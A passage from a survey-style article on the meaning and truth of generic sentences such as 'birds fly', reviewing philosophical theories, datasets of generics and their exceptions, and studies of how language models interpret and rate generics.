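Sterken adds an error theory for sentences such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", on which they are false and people are mistaken to accept them. The theory has some appeal, since a reader told that an unknown insect carries a virus may well conclude that nearly all of those insects do. But people accept the mosquito sentence while knowing that very few mosquitoes are infected, so they would have to be wrong about what their own sentence means. That is possible, but it needs stronger evidence than the awkwardness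 of fitting the sentence into a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the error theory makes Sterken's account even more flexible. If the account can both vary the meaning of a generic and treat speakers' judgments about it as mistaken, few judgments could count against the account.

### Stereotypes and prototypes

Some linguists in the 1970s and 1980s proposed that generics express what people associate with a kind. On one version, "tigers are striped" is true because the culturally accepted stereotype of a tiger has stripes. On another, it is true because the prototype, the typical example people use when they think about tigers, has stripes.

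False stereotypes are the obvious problem for the stereotype view. Many people think of snakes as slimy, so the view would make "snakes are slimy" true, even though snakes have dry skin. We can also say without contradiction that people think snakes are slimy but they aren't, which would be hard to explain if the generic were only about what people think. Cohen also suggests that the stereotypical primary school teacher may well be female, yet "primary school teachers are female" is not true.

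Stereotypes help explain why people say certain generics, and probably why language models repeat them. But they would be a nearly useless standard of truth for a chatbot, because a popular mistake that the model learned from its training text would count as true.

### What each standard says about the test sentences

The table compares the standards. The normality column uses Asher and Pelletier's repaired theory, and the probability column uses Cohen's, with the divisions of each kind that best suit his theory. The speaker-and-listener column uses the comparisons chosen earlier for Tessler and Goodman's model. The "context" entries assume an ordinary conversation and follow most speakers' judgments, except where the error theory applies. The stereotype entries are guesses about what the stereotypes are. Liebesman's view has no column because it leaves open when a kind has a property.

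| Sentence | Accepted verdict | Normality | Probability | Speaker and listener | Default generalization | Context | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are mammals | True | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| Birds fly | True | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| Ducks lay eggs | True | True | True | True | True | True | Probably true |
| Ducks are female | False | False | False | Undecided | False | False | Probably false |
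| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | True | True | True | True | True | False | Probably true |
| Books are paperbacks | False | False | False | True | False | False | Unclear |
| Humans are right-handed | False | False | False | True | False | False | Probably true |

Three columns match the accepted verdicts exactly, but this is weak evidence for those theories, because they were designed with such sentences in mind. A grader would also have to supply what each theory leaves open: the right alternatives for the repaired normality theory, the salient divisions for Cohen's, and the line between positive and negative exceptions for Leslie's.

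The standards give the same verdict on the first three sentences, and none clearly makes "ducks are female" true. A grader can therefore mark claims about what a kind of animal is, how it moves and how it reproduces without choosing a theory, as long as the facts are as clear as they are for ducks.

Graders do have to choose how to mark generics about rare but striking properties. Marking the mosquito sentence true fits how people use it, including people who know how few mosquitoes are infected. Sterken would mark it false, which guards against readers taking it to mean that most mosquitoes are infected. The case for "true" is stronger, because a grader can note separately that the sentence is likely to mislead, whereas readers would take a verdict of "false" to mean that mosquitoes don't spread the virus.

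The grader also has to decide how to treat properties that are merely common. *Generics and the Ways of Normality* (Nickel, 2008) contrasts views on which a generic describes what is the case most of the time with views on which it describes a feature that we focus on in inquiry. A grader who prefers the first will accept "books are paperbacks", as the average participant in Ryu and colleagues' study did. The second gives a reason to reject it, since nothing about being a book explains the soft cover. This view is the better choice when the user wants to know what a kind is like. When the user only wants to know what to expect from the next book they pick up, the majority matters, and "most books are paperbacks" would have answered the question without raising the dispute.

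## Datasets of generics, instances and exceptions

To apply any standard of truth to a generic, a grader needs to know what members of the kind are like, which members are exceptions, and why. Since 2020, researchers have built several large collections of generics, most of them for purposes other than checking a chatbot's claims, such as giving question-answering programs some common sense or studying how people use generics. None of the collections records what share of a kind has a property, and only some include truth labels.

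### GenericsKB

Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built *GenericsKB* by filtering about 1.7 billion sentences. Nearly all came from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, and the rest from Simple English Wikipedia and a collection of mostly scientific text. After removing computer code, garbled text and other noise, they applied 27 handwritten rules, which left 3.4 million sentences. The rules favored bare plurals and rejected any sentence with a personal pronoun, a digit, a negation or a modal verb such as "would".

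GenericsKB's ban on negations removed sentences like "penguins do not fly", though "penguins are flightless" could still get through. A grader who finds no exception in GenericsKB therefore has only weak evidence that none exists.

Crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) then labeled 10,000 of the sentences by whether each expressed a "useful, general truth". Two people labeled each sentence, and they agreed 70.1% of the time (κ = 0.52). About two thirds of the labels they agreed on were "no", but a sentence could be rejected without being false. Workers were told to reject "Apple makes lots of iPhones" because it is about a company, and "free parking is provided" because it makes no sense on its own.

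The team trained a classifier on these labels and used it to score all 3.4 million sentences. It was right on 83% of the labeled sentences held back for testing. Nearly every score in GenericsKB is therefore the classifier's prediction of what a crowdworker would have answered.

A smaller version, GenericsKB-Best, has 1,020,868 sentences. Of these, 774,621 are natural sentences that scored above a cutoff, which the team set at the point where a sentence was more likely to be good than bad. A program built the other 246,247, including the short entries of the type "X is part of Y", from existing databases.

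Two annotators checked 100 of the natural sentences in GenericsKB-Best and found that 85% were useful general truths. A different team later had crowdworkers check 1,000 sentences, and they accepted only 76%. The samples may explain part of the gap, since a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven points, and the later sample apparently included sentences built from databases.

Many of the bad entries are sentences that need their original context. "All results are confidential" must have been about some particular results. "Parking is illegal" also needs context, while "murder is illegal" does not, but a program needs knowledge of the world to tell them apart. Other entries are wrong. The examples that Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues chose to illustrate the collection include "trees live in cavities or hollows", which is true of some owls but not of trees. Each natural sentence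 comes with its surrounding sentences, so a grader can often work out what went wrong.

### Gen-A-tomic

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, also called I2D2, that uses a language model to write generics instead of collecting them from text. The resulting collection is called Gen-A-tomic.

The team began with about 39,000 everyday things and goals, which a program turned into 1.6 million openings such as "a bicycle has". GPT-2 XL, a small language model even by the standards of 2022, completed each opening ten times. To keep the sentences short, the team allowed at most one preposition in a completion and no connectives such as "although". This produced about 16 million statements. Many were false or garbled, so the team filtered them with a classifier called the critic. They then trained GPT-2 XL further on statements that passed the filter and repeated the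 process. Before filtering, 45% of the model's statements were valid in the first round, 58% in the second and 62% in the third.

The critic was trained on about 12,000 statements that crowdworkers had labeled "generally true", "generally false", "don't know" or "Huh?!?" (garbled or too vague to judge). The instructions listed "dogs have four legs" as true, "during Christmas you buy gifts" as mostly true, and "a dog can have five legs" as false. None of the examples covered a property that only a minority of the kind has, so workers had to decide for themselves whether "ducks lay eggs" is "generally" true.

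Workers answered from general knowledge and chose "don't know" if they would have needed to look something up. The labels therefore record what crowdworkers believe. An earlier internal study found that over 90% of the team's annotators were English speakers from the United States.

Crowdworkers accepted over 90% of a sample of 1,000 statements from Gen-A-tomic, compared with 76% for GenericsKB. The comparison favors Gen-A-tomic, because its critic was trained on labels collected under the same instructions that these crowdworkers followed, while the GenericsKB classifier was trained on a different criterion. Bhagavatula and colleagues also report that at least two of three workers chose the same label 92.5% of the time, but three people choosing at random among four labels would do so 62.5% of the time, and more often if most of them favored one label.

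Gen-A-tomic has over 8 million statements. If 10% of them are bad, that is more than 800,000 bad statements. Many of the good ones convey very little, such as "a board game can be fun", which hardly any evidence could show to be false. That statement gives little support to a chatbot's claim that board games *are* fun.

### Why two true entries can give a false answer

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues wanted programs to combine generics. Asked what can cause a forest fire, for example, a program could answer "storms" and explain that storms can produce lightning and lightning can start fires. But the same method can go wrong, as Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly*. A program that finds "penguins are birds" and "birds can fly" will conclude that penguins can fly:

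penguin(x) ⇒ bird(x)
bird(x) ⇒ can-fly(x)
therefore penguin(x) ⇒ can-fly(x)

Here ⇒ means "if so, then always". The conclusion follows from the two lines above it, and "penguins are birds" has no exceptions, so the mistake is in the second line, which turns a generic into a claim about all birds. Removing false sentences from the collection wouldn't prevent the error, because both of the original sentences are true. The same mistake leads from "drakes are ducks" and "ducks lay eggs" to the false conclusion that drakes lay eggs.

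"Birds can fly" supports a default inference, a reasonable conclusion about an individual that we withdraw if the individual turns out to be an exception. If all we know about Polly is that she is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that she can fly, until we learn that she is a penguin. A grader checking a claim about penguins should therefore look for entries about penguins before relying on entries about birds, which works only if someone has recorded the exceptions.

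### Generating instantiations and exceptions

Allaway and colleagues built a program that takes a generic, such as "birds can fly", and writes instantiations ("owls can fly") and exceptions ("penguins can't fly").

1. **Classify the generic.** Annotators sort generics into three types. In a quasi-definitional generic, the property is essential to the kind ("stars produce radiation"). In a principled one, the property is strongly associated with the kind or is striking ("sharks attack swimmers"). In a characterizing one, the connection is looser but still not an accident ("cars have radios"). "Birds can fly" is principled.

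2. **Derive the templates.** The logical form of a principled generic is bird(x) and fly(y) ⇒ can(x, y), where y can be any type of flying. An instantiation has to satisfy bird(x) and fly(y) and can(x, y). Replacing ⇒ with "and" keeps out airplanes, which satisfy the original formula but aren't birds. An exception has to satisfy bird(x) and fly(y) and not can(x, y).

3. **Fill in the templates.** The program gets types of bird from GPT-3 and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and types of flying from ConceptNet. It can then make openings such as "sparrows can" and "penguins can't", which must continue with a form of "fly", or "birds can't", which must continue with something like "soar" or "glide". An exception never narrows both the bird and the flying, because "penguins can't fly long distances" would leave open whether they can fly short ones.

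4. **Generate candidates.** GPT-2 XL reads the generic, a connective such as "however" and one of the openings, and completes the sentence using the required words. The template doesn't specify which birds are flightless, so the candidates could include "owls can't fly" as well as "penguins can't fly".

5. **Filter the candidates.** A classifier removes sentences that are false ("owls can't fly") or too vague ("birds can do things"). Another checks that each remaining sentence really is an instantiation or an exception.

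The team ran the program on 653 generics from Gen-A-tomic. It generated 52,768 candidates. Of these, 28,317 passed the filter for truth and vagueness, and 18,859 passed both filters. The final set has 12,562 instantiations and 6,297 exceptions. It still contains errors, because the classifiers were right only 75% to 77% of the time on test sentences.

Annotators judged the five highest-ranked sentences of each type for every generic. They accepted 88% of the instantiations but only 62% of the exceptions, so a grader who looks up five exceptions should expect about two to be bad. The share of accepted exceptions rose to 79% when the team kept only those that another program had labeled as contradicting the generic. The label is technically wrong, since "birds can fly" and "penguins can't fly" are both true, but filtering by it still improved the results.

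The sentences most useful to a grader were the least reliable. Annotators accepted 47% of 43 exceptions of the form "penguins can't fly", and 30% of 30 of the form "birds can't soar". Most of the other exceptions name a different property instead of a member that lacks the original one. Allaway and colleagues count "stars produce light" as an exception to "stars produce radiation" because it rules out the reading that stars produce *only* radiation. But it is no reason to mark the generic false, since every star produces radiation and light is a form of radiation. Similarly, "semiautomatics can be used for target practice" is listed as an exception to a generic about guns being used for hunting, but is no reason to mark that generic false.

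The set leaves out generics about nationalities, professions and other groups of people, because the program might have written stereotypes. A later set covers 16,655 generics. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) used such data in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* to test whether language models overgeneralize.

### ConGen and MGen

GenericsKB gives only a few sentences around each generic, and Gen-A-tomic gives no context. If Sterken is right that context helps fix what a generic means, a grader may need more of the text. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, built ConGen for this reason. They were also wary of noise in GenericsKB, where the first entries with "some" include "some aardvarks dig holes", which would be better with "most" or "all".

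ConGen draws on 1.45 million documents from Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, and on Reddit comments from June and July 2024. A classifier and a list of forbidden words narrowed these down to a few thousand candidates. The list included "can", which ruled out "birds can fly" but not "birds fly". The researchers then labeled each candidate by hand as a generic, a sentence quantified with "all", "most" or "some", or irrelevant. One author did most of the labeling. The resulting dataset has 2,873 sentences, of which 970 are generics.

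The sentences in ConGen have no truth labels. The generics include "old people are savage" and "succulents release CO2 in the day and O2 at night", which is backward, since succulents release their oxygen by day. ConGen is good evidence of what people write, including their mistakes and insults. So far, researchers have mainly used it to measure what quantity language models infer from generics.

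MGen, the much larger collection by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, has the same limitation, since the two annotators who checked 300 of its sentences judged only whether they were generic. It contains 3.2 million generics and nearly a million sentences quantified with one of 11 words, from "all" to "normally". The accompanying texts average over 5,000 words, compared with 147 in GenericsKB-Best, so a grader can usually see what the writer was talking about.

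MGen also covers more kinds of thing. In samples of 200,000 sentences, MGen had 18,836 different subject nouns, compared with 14,445 in the natural sentences of GenericsKB-Best and 12,120 in Gen-A-tomic. "People" is the most common word in its generics apart from function words such as "the", so it has plenty on the groups that the exemplar set leaves out. It includes only sentences that begin with a plural subject, so a grader looking for "a duck lays eggs" has to search for "ducks lay eggs".

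Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues warn that language models have probably trained on the web pages and papers that MGen draws from. This is a problem both for testing a model on MGen and for using MGen to grade a chatbot's claims. If a claim appears in MGen, the chatbot may have learned it from the same page, so the match is not independent support.

### Datasets from 2026

Abassy and colleagues turned the 970 generics in ConGen into 732 items for testing language models. A program split each sentence into a kind and a property ("a millipede", "eats ...") and proposed a broader category to compare the kind with. A language model flagged 253 doubtful conversions, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The model also approved 209 of the comparison categories, and two annotators reviewed the other 557. They agreed on 394, or 71%, and a third person settled the rest. These disagreements suggest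 that choosing a comparison category is hard even for people who have thought about it, which matters when a standard of truth depends on the comparison.

The 732 items have no human acceptability ratings. A grader who needs such ratings still has to use the 84 sentences that Ryu and colleagues tested.

ISAAC, the collection of Reddit posts about social groups, has no truth labels. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences to argue that generics don't express quantities.

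Other work tests reasoning about exceptions. *ABD* (2026) gives a model small artificial worlds in which a rule normally holds but some observations conflict with it. The model has to write a formula that picks out the exceptions, and a program checks whether the formula is consistent with the observations and whether it marks as few objects as possible as abnormal. *DERELAB* (2026) generates problems in defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. A good score on either would suggest that a model can handle exceptions it knows about, but a grader couldn't use either to check facts such as whether penguins fly.

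### Choosing where to look

| Resource | Size | What people labeled | Measured quality | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericsKB-Best | 1.02 million sentences | Whether a sentence is a useful general truth | 76% or 85% good, depending on the check | Has someone stated this as a general fact? |
| Gen-A-tomic | Over 8 million statements | Whether a statement is generally true | About 90% good | Would a typical American crowdworker accept it? |
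| Exemplars for 653 generics | 18,859 sentences | Whether a sentence is true, and whether it is an instantiation or exception | 88% of top instantiations and 62% of top exceptions valid | Which cases should I check? |
| ConGen | 2,873 sentences, 970 of them generics | Whether a sentence is generic or quantified | One author labeled most of it | What do people mean by sentences like this in context? |
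| MGen | 4.15 million sentences, 3.18 million of them generics | Whether a sentence is generic (300 checked) | 87% of labels "generic" | Do writers make this claim with a generic, or with a word such as "most"? |

Suppose a chatbot writes that succulents release oxygen at night. ConGen contains a sentence that supports it, and a crowdworker who had heard the same thing might well label it "generally true". Only a source on plant biology would show that it is wrong. The exemplar set is more useful for a claim like "birds can fly", where the facts are well known but the exceptions are hard to remember, as long as the grader confirms each exception elsewhere before counting it against the claim.

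## Measuring what quantity a model reads into a generic

None of these datasets records how many members of a kind the writer of a generic had in mind. Researchers have tried to estimate this with language models, which learn from text how people use generics and the words "all", "most" and "some". They can ask a chatbot, but its answer can change with small changes to the question, and the training that turns a language model into a chatbot may also affect the answer. They can instead look at the probabilities a model gives to words.

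### Surprisal and p-acceptability

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it in its context:

surprisal = −log P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal rises as probability falls. Suppose a model gives "stripes" the following probabilities after four openings. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

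| Opening | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers have | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Tigers have | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Most tigers have | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Some tigers have | 0.10 | 2.30 |

In the paper that introduced ConGen, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues use this comparison to define p-acceptability. They put "all", "most", "some" or nothing before a sentence and find the version in which the property has the lowest surprisal. In the tiger example, that is "all". If the property takes up several tokens (words or pieces of words), they average the surprisal of those tokens. They don't count the probability of the quantifier, so "some" gets no advantage from being a common way to start a sentence.

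The differences in surprisal can be small. On a poster about the work, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give the surprisals for "wasps eat the bad beetles" as 3.22 with no quantifier, 3.20 with "all", 3.13 with "most" and 3.01 with "some". If these are natural logarithms, a typical token of "the bad beetles" has a probability of about 4.9% after "some wasps eat" and 4.0% after "wasps eat". The method labels the sentence "some" and discards the margin.

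### Testing the method on sentences with known quantifiers

The team ran the method with three open models from Mistral. If a sentence originally had a quantifier, they removed it and checked whether the method restored it. For each group of sentences in ConGen and in the bare plurals of GenericsKB, the method most often chose the original quantifier, or no quantifier if the sentences were generics. When it got a ConGen sentence with "some" wrong, it usually chose "most" and rarely "all", as one would expect from a measure that tracks quantity.

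The method is a poor way to tell whether an isolated sentence was originally generic. Without surrounding text, the smallest model, Mistral-7B, favored the version with no quantifier for 34% of ConGen's generics, when a random choice among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Abassy and colleagues later repeated the comparison with six other models of about the same size. These favored the version with no quantifier for only 2% to 24% of generics, which is no better than guessing.

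It is better at sorting generics by quantity. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset in the same tests, the generics that fitted "all" best had the highest average rated prevalence and those that fitted "some" best had the lowest. The prevalence ratings for ConGen came from the models, so only the results on Ryu and colleagues' 84 sentences show agreement with people.

Abassy and colleagues also found that people rate a generic as more acceptable when the model gives its property a higher probability. The correlation was only 0.39 to 0.46, however, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 when the researchers asked the models to rate the sentences. They suggest that probabilities also depend on how common and how long the words are, and on how often people write such statements. Asking the model is therefore a better way to predict whether people will accept a generic than measuring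 surprisal.

### How many generics are weak

Some generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", are acceptable although only a minority of the kind has the property. Philosophers call these weak generics, and Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues were the first to estimate how common they are. They removed the option of no quantifier and recorded whether "all", "most" or "some" fit each generic best. In ConGen, "all" and "most" each fit best for about 40% of the generics, and "some" for about 18%. In GenericsKB, "some" fit best for 23% with the largest model. Abassy and colleagues found a similar share for "some" in ConGen, 19% to 27%, even with the option of no quantifier available.

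Philosophers usually illustrate weak generics with dangers such as malaria, but most of the sentences in this group were about harmless things, such as "plastics bind heavy metals" and "birds grind seeds with pebbles in their gizzard".

However, the group also includes "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of every modern bird. "Red blood cells transport oxygen" fitted "most" best, and the false sentence about succulents releasing oxygen at night fitted "all". The labels evidently depend on how people phrase things as well as on how many members have the property. The finding that about a fifth of generics are weak is therefore an estimate of how many resemble sentences with "some". Finding out how many are true of only a minority would require checking the facts for a sample of generics.

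The 40% for "all" has the same problem. Some of these generics are definitions without exceptions. Others may have exceptions that the model's probabilities don't reflect, and the team had no labels to separate the two.

### What the surrounding text changes

The same team then added the text that came before each sentence, four tokens at a time. In a short version of the paper, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues report that the first 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, raised the method's success rate on generics from 35% to 50%. The rate rose much less for sentences with quantifiers. Text from unrelated documents didn't help, so the improvement depended on what the text was about, not just its length.

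Questions seem to be part of the explanation. The researchers looked at the shortest stretch of text the method needed to choose correctly. For generics, 37% of these stretches contained a question, compared with 20% of the full contexts, even though the full contexts were longer. People often answer questions about a kind with a generic, so a preceding question may make a generic more likely.

The team concludes that generics are sensitive to context in a way that sentences with "all", "most" or "some" are not. Extra context helped to predict that the writer would use a generic, but when the researchers again allowed only "all", "most" and "some", it hardly changed how often each of them won. These totals don't settle whether Sterken is right that context determines what quantity a generic expresses, because individual sentences could have switched in both directions and canceled out. A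 direct test of her view would put the same sentence, such as "cats are black", into different conversations, whereas each ConGen sentence appeared only with its own text or with random text.

Evidence of context sensitivity wouldn't refute Leslie either. Almotahari argues in *Generic Cognition* that generics can express the mind's default generalizations and still depend on context, because fast, automatic thinking is sensitive to context.

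### Stereotypes and invented peoples

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also applied the method to 504 stereotypes. Some were about real groups and others about invented ones with names that sound like nationalities, such as "craguils". Each stereotype appeared in three forms, such as "craguils are murderers", "craguil people are murderers" and "people who are craguil are murderers".

With Mistral-7B, "all" was the best fit for negative stereotypes and "most" was the best fit for positive ones. Changing negative stereotypes to the "people who are" form made "some" the most common result for real groups, but "all" remained the most common for invented groups. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, "all" was less common and "some" more common for real groups, but "all" was still common for invented ones. Instruction tuning may have reduced the bias for the groups it covered without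 generalizing to others.

The team links the difference between negative and positive stereotypes to the theory that people generalize more readily from striking properties, but the sentences don't isolate that cause. The negative list mixes insults, such as "smell bad" and "are greedy and stingy with money", with dangers, such as "are murderers". Many of the real positive sentences were about food and traditions, such as loving gazpacho in the summer. People who write insults may use "all" more often than people who write about food, and a model would learn that pattern whether or not danger played a role.

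### An earlier study with a negative result

Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024) found little sign in *Quantifying Generalizations* that model probabilities reflect quantifiers at all. They collected 1,837 sentences and paired each with the quantifier people would prefer.

| Example, with the preferred quantifier added | Sentences in the group |
|---|---|
| All whales are mammals | 500 |
| Most clocks are round | 217 |
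| Some oranges are used for juice | 500 |
| Few smugglers transport umbrellas | 120 |
| No unicycles clean dishes | 500 |

If a model's probabilities reflected the meaning of quantifiers, "no unicycles clean dishes" would have a lower surprisal than "all unicycles clean dishes". It generally didn't in tests of models including BERT, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. Most of the models favored "some", "most" and "all" in all five groups, including the sentences about unicycles and smugglers.

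The two teams measured different things. Collacciani and colleagues averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, including the quantifier and the subject. This can hide the effect of a quantifier, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the three words of "tigers have stripes" have surprisals of 10, 2 and 1.4, which average 4.47, and the four words of "all tigers have stripes" have surprisals of 5, 8, 2 and 1.2, which average 4.05. The average is 0.42 lower with "all", but very little of that difference comes from "stripes". Most of it comes from the opening words, which have nothing to do with whether tigers have stripes.

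Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tried both measures on ConGen's generics with Mistral-7B. The whole-sentence measure gave the correct answer, the version with no quantifier, for only 0.7% of them, and the measure restricted to the property did so for 34%. With 128 tokens of preceding text, the whole-sentence measure reached 32%, probably because the earlier text made the subject predictable. Since both measures were applied to the same model, the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

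Akshat Gupta's 2023 study of "most" and "few" measured the surprisal of critical words, such as "mail" in "most postmen carry mail", and the models were right only about half the time. Collacciani and colleagues attribute this to a constant preference for "most", which is right for postmen carrying mail and wrong for postmen carrying oil. The p-acceptability experiments didn't include "few" or "no", so they don't show that model probabilities reflect quantifiers that reverse a claim.

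Collacciani and colleagues note a similar pattern in people's N400, an electrical response in the brain that indicates how unexpected a word is. In experiments, readers' N400 depended mainly on whether a property was typical. Changing "most" to "few" didn't reverse this effect, although it did affect how plausible people later judged the sentence to be. Surprisal may be closer to that quick response than to a considered judgment. When the team instead asked chatbot versions of Llama-2 and Mistral for the right quantifier, the models again showed no strong sensitivity to quantifiers, but their answers changed if the prompt included the generic.

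### Telling a model something new about bears

With familiar sentences, we can't tell whether a model's probabilities reflect the generic form or what the model has learned about tigers and whales. Using unfamiliar properties avoids this problem. In 2002, the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told adults and children aged four and over that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Participants said yes most often after "all bears", followed by "bears" and then "some bears".

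Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They began with ten models and, like Gelman's team, gave pretests. In the first, a model had to identify what was in five pictures of each of 1,222 kinds of thing, and to reject wrong answers such as "cougar" for an aardvark. The second tested "all" and "some" with pictures and short descriptions. Many of the models did badly when the correct answer was that *all* the objects had a property. For example, if they were told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, they tended to answer "no" when asked whether all the blocks were red.

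Only two models, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, did well enough on both pretests. The main experiment used 100 kinds that both models had identified perfectly and ten made-up properties, such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone". The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to questions such as "does this bear have the T9 hormone?" Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after a statement about "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears". The order was the same whether the question came with a picture or referred only to "my bear". After a generic statement, "yes" was less probable for inanimate kinds than for animals.

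The team also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. In the middle layers of the larger model, the activations for "every bear is daxable" were close to those for "all bears are daxable", and those for "a bear is daxable" were close to those for "bears are daxable". The model therefore grouped the sentences by what a listener can infer from them, not just by their wording. The team didn't alter the activations, so they can't say whether this grouping causes the models' answers.

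This is better evidence than surprisal that a model can treat a generic as a claim of its own, weaker than "all" and stronger than "some", because the models had no facts about daxable bears to draw on. However, the evidence comes from two closely related models, tested only in English. The experiment also left out "most bears", which would presumably fall between "all" and "some" too, so the results would look the same if the models treated "bears" as short for "most bears".

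### Do these patterns show that generics aren't about quantity?

Most semanticists think that a generic contains a silent quantifier, Gen. In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues use language models to argue against this view. They compare the probabilities models give to thousands of natural generics and quantified sentences. Put step by step, with the assumption that links the data to the conclusion spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

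1. Model probabilities reproduce many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, so they are a reasonable guide to meaning.
2. They also show that people use generics differently from the corresponding quantified sentences.
3. If generics contained a quantifier, people would use them much as they use some quantified counterpart.
4. So generics are not quantificational.

According to Abassy and colleagues' summary of the paper, no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. This was already widely accepted because of examples such as the seven test sentences, but evidence from thousands of natural sentences makes it harder to dismiss those examples as unusual cases picked by philosophers. However, a generic could differ from "all", "most" and "some" and still be a claim about quantity, so the argument depends on its third step.

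That step is doubtful because people can use sentences differently even when their logical form is the same. "Ducks lay eggs" and "cars have radios" have the same grammar, but only the first names a characteristic property. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models could learn this distinction from text. After controlling for prevalence and cue validity, only the largest models tested judged the two types of sentence differently. If models can learn a difference that isn't in a sentence's structure, a difference in how they treat generics and quantified sentences doesn't show that the structures differ.

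People also choose between a generic and a quantified sentence for reasons other than meaning. A writer asked how many birds fly will probably use a quantifier, while one asked what birds are like will probably use a generic. A language model trained on their writing would learn this difference even if both sentences expressed the same quantity. Relatedly, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suggest in their short paper on p-acceptability that the quantity the method detects could be something speakers convey by using a generic, rather than part of its literal meaning.

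Defenders of Gen can best reply that the theory never predicted a match with "all", "most" or "some". Those words attach to a noun, while on the standard view, as Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues describe it in *MGen*, Gen works more like an adverb such as "usually". Lee and Nguyen would add that its strength varies with context. If Gen is close to "all" in one conversation and "most" in another, no single word could replace it everywhere, although every generic would still express some quantity.

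This reply answers the argument, but it makes Gen difficult to test. An unpronounced quantifier that matches no spoken word and changes with the context could fit almost any pattern of use. This difficulty doesn't show that the rival theories are right, though. *Are generics quantificational?* (Kirkpatrick 2024) examines a separate, theoretical argument from philosophers who think generics express the mind's default generalizations. A theory on which generics describe the kind itself would also have to explain the patterns.

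A fairer test would compare generics with versions that contain "usually", "generally" and "normally" in the same surrounding text, and measure how much the three adverbs differ from one another. If "usually" and "generally" differ as much from each other as either does from the plain generic, differences of that size can't show that generics lack a quantifier. If the adverbs behave alike and generics differ from all of them, believers in Gen would need to explain why.

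## Testing which generics a model accepts

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a generic is acceptable. Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models the same questions about acceptability, prevalence and cue validity that Ryu, Yang and Park had asked people, using the same scales. They sent each question in a separate message and told the model to answer with a single number. The questions covered the 84 sentences that people had rated and the 732 natural generics from ConGen.

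Six of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four were larger, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B. These ten answered directly. The other two, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

On the 64 feature sentences that people had rated, the correlation between a model's acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 for OLMo-3-7B to 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B, both small models. The reasoning models' prevalence ratings matched people's as closely as any model's did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.85, but the correlations for their acceptability ratings were only 0.68 and 0.58. A model can therefore rate how common a property is much as people do and still differ from them on which generics it accepts.

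### Prevalence and cue validity

For sentences such as "dogs are mammals", all twelve models gave higher acceptability ratings when they gave higher prevalence ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, compared with 0.87 for people. They fell to between 0.37 and 0.60 on natural sentences of this type, apparently because the models were unsure of the facts. The models agreed much less with one another about prevalence in the natural sentences, which include claims such as "rabbits are hind gut fermenters". In every model, acceptability followed prevalence more closely on the half of these sentences where the models agreed most. Mistral-7B's correlation, for example, was 0.62 on that half and 0.08 on the other.

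Feature sentences are a harder test because the more distinctive a property is, the less its prevalence matters to people's judgments. Abassy and colleagues predicted the models' ratings from people's estimates of prevalence and cue validity. All twelve models showed this pattern, but it was statistically significant in only two. With 64 sentences, a real but weak effect is easy to miss. On the 582 natural feature sentences, using ratings averaged across similar models, the pattern was significant in seven.

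Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale. If a sentence about a distinctive property is already rated near +3, higher prevalence can't raise the rating much, so prevalence will seem to matter less for distinctive properties even if the model gives it the same weight for every property. In an analysis of each model's own ratings of the natural sentences, four models showed a significant trade-off, but only one did when the analysis allowed for this ceiling. Including the trade-off also rarely improved predictions of ratings for sentences held back from the fitting. The evidence that the models' ratings depend on both prevalence and cue validity is good, but the evidence that they trade one off against the other as people do is weak.

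### What else affects a model's rating

Prevalence and cue validity explain 3% to 42% of the variance in the models' ratings of the feature sentences, compared with 55% for people. Noise may account for some of the gap, since people's ratings are averages and each model gave one whole number per sentence.

To look for other influences, Abassy and colleagues drew on psychology and asked the models whether each property was characteristic of the kind and whether it was striking. They based two more questions on the models' own explanations. The six small models had explained their reasoning before rating the 84 sentences, and the researchers compared the words used in rejections and acceptances. "Incorrect", "all", "generalization" and "misleading" were more common in rejections, while "correct", "known", "fact" and "clear" were more common in acceptances. The researchers therefore also had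 each model rate how factually accurate a sentence was and how far it went beyond what was warranted, which they call overreach.

The table shows how much of the variance in acceptability these ratings together explain. The first three columns of figures cover the 64 feature sentences rated by people, and the last covers the natural feature sentences.

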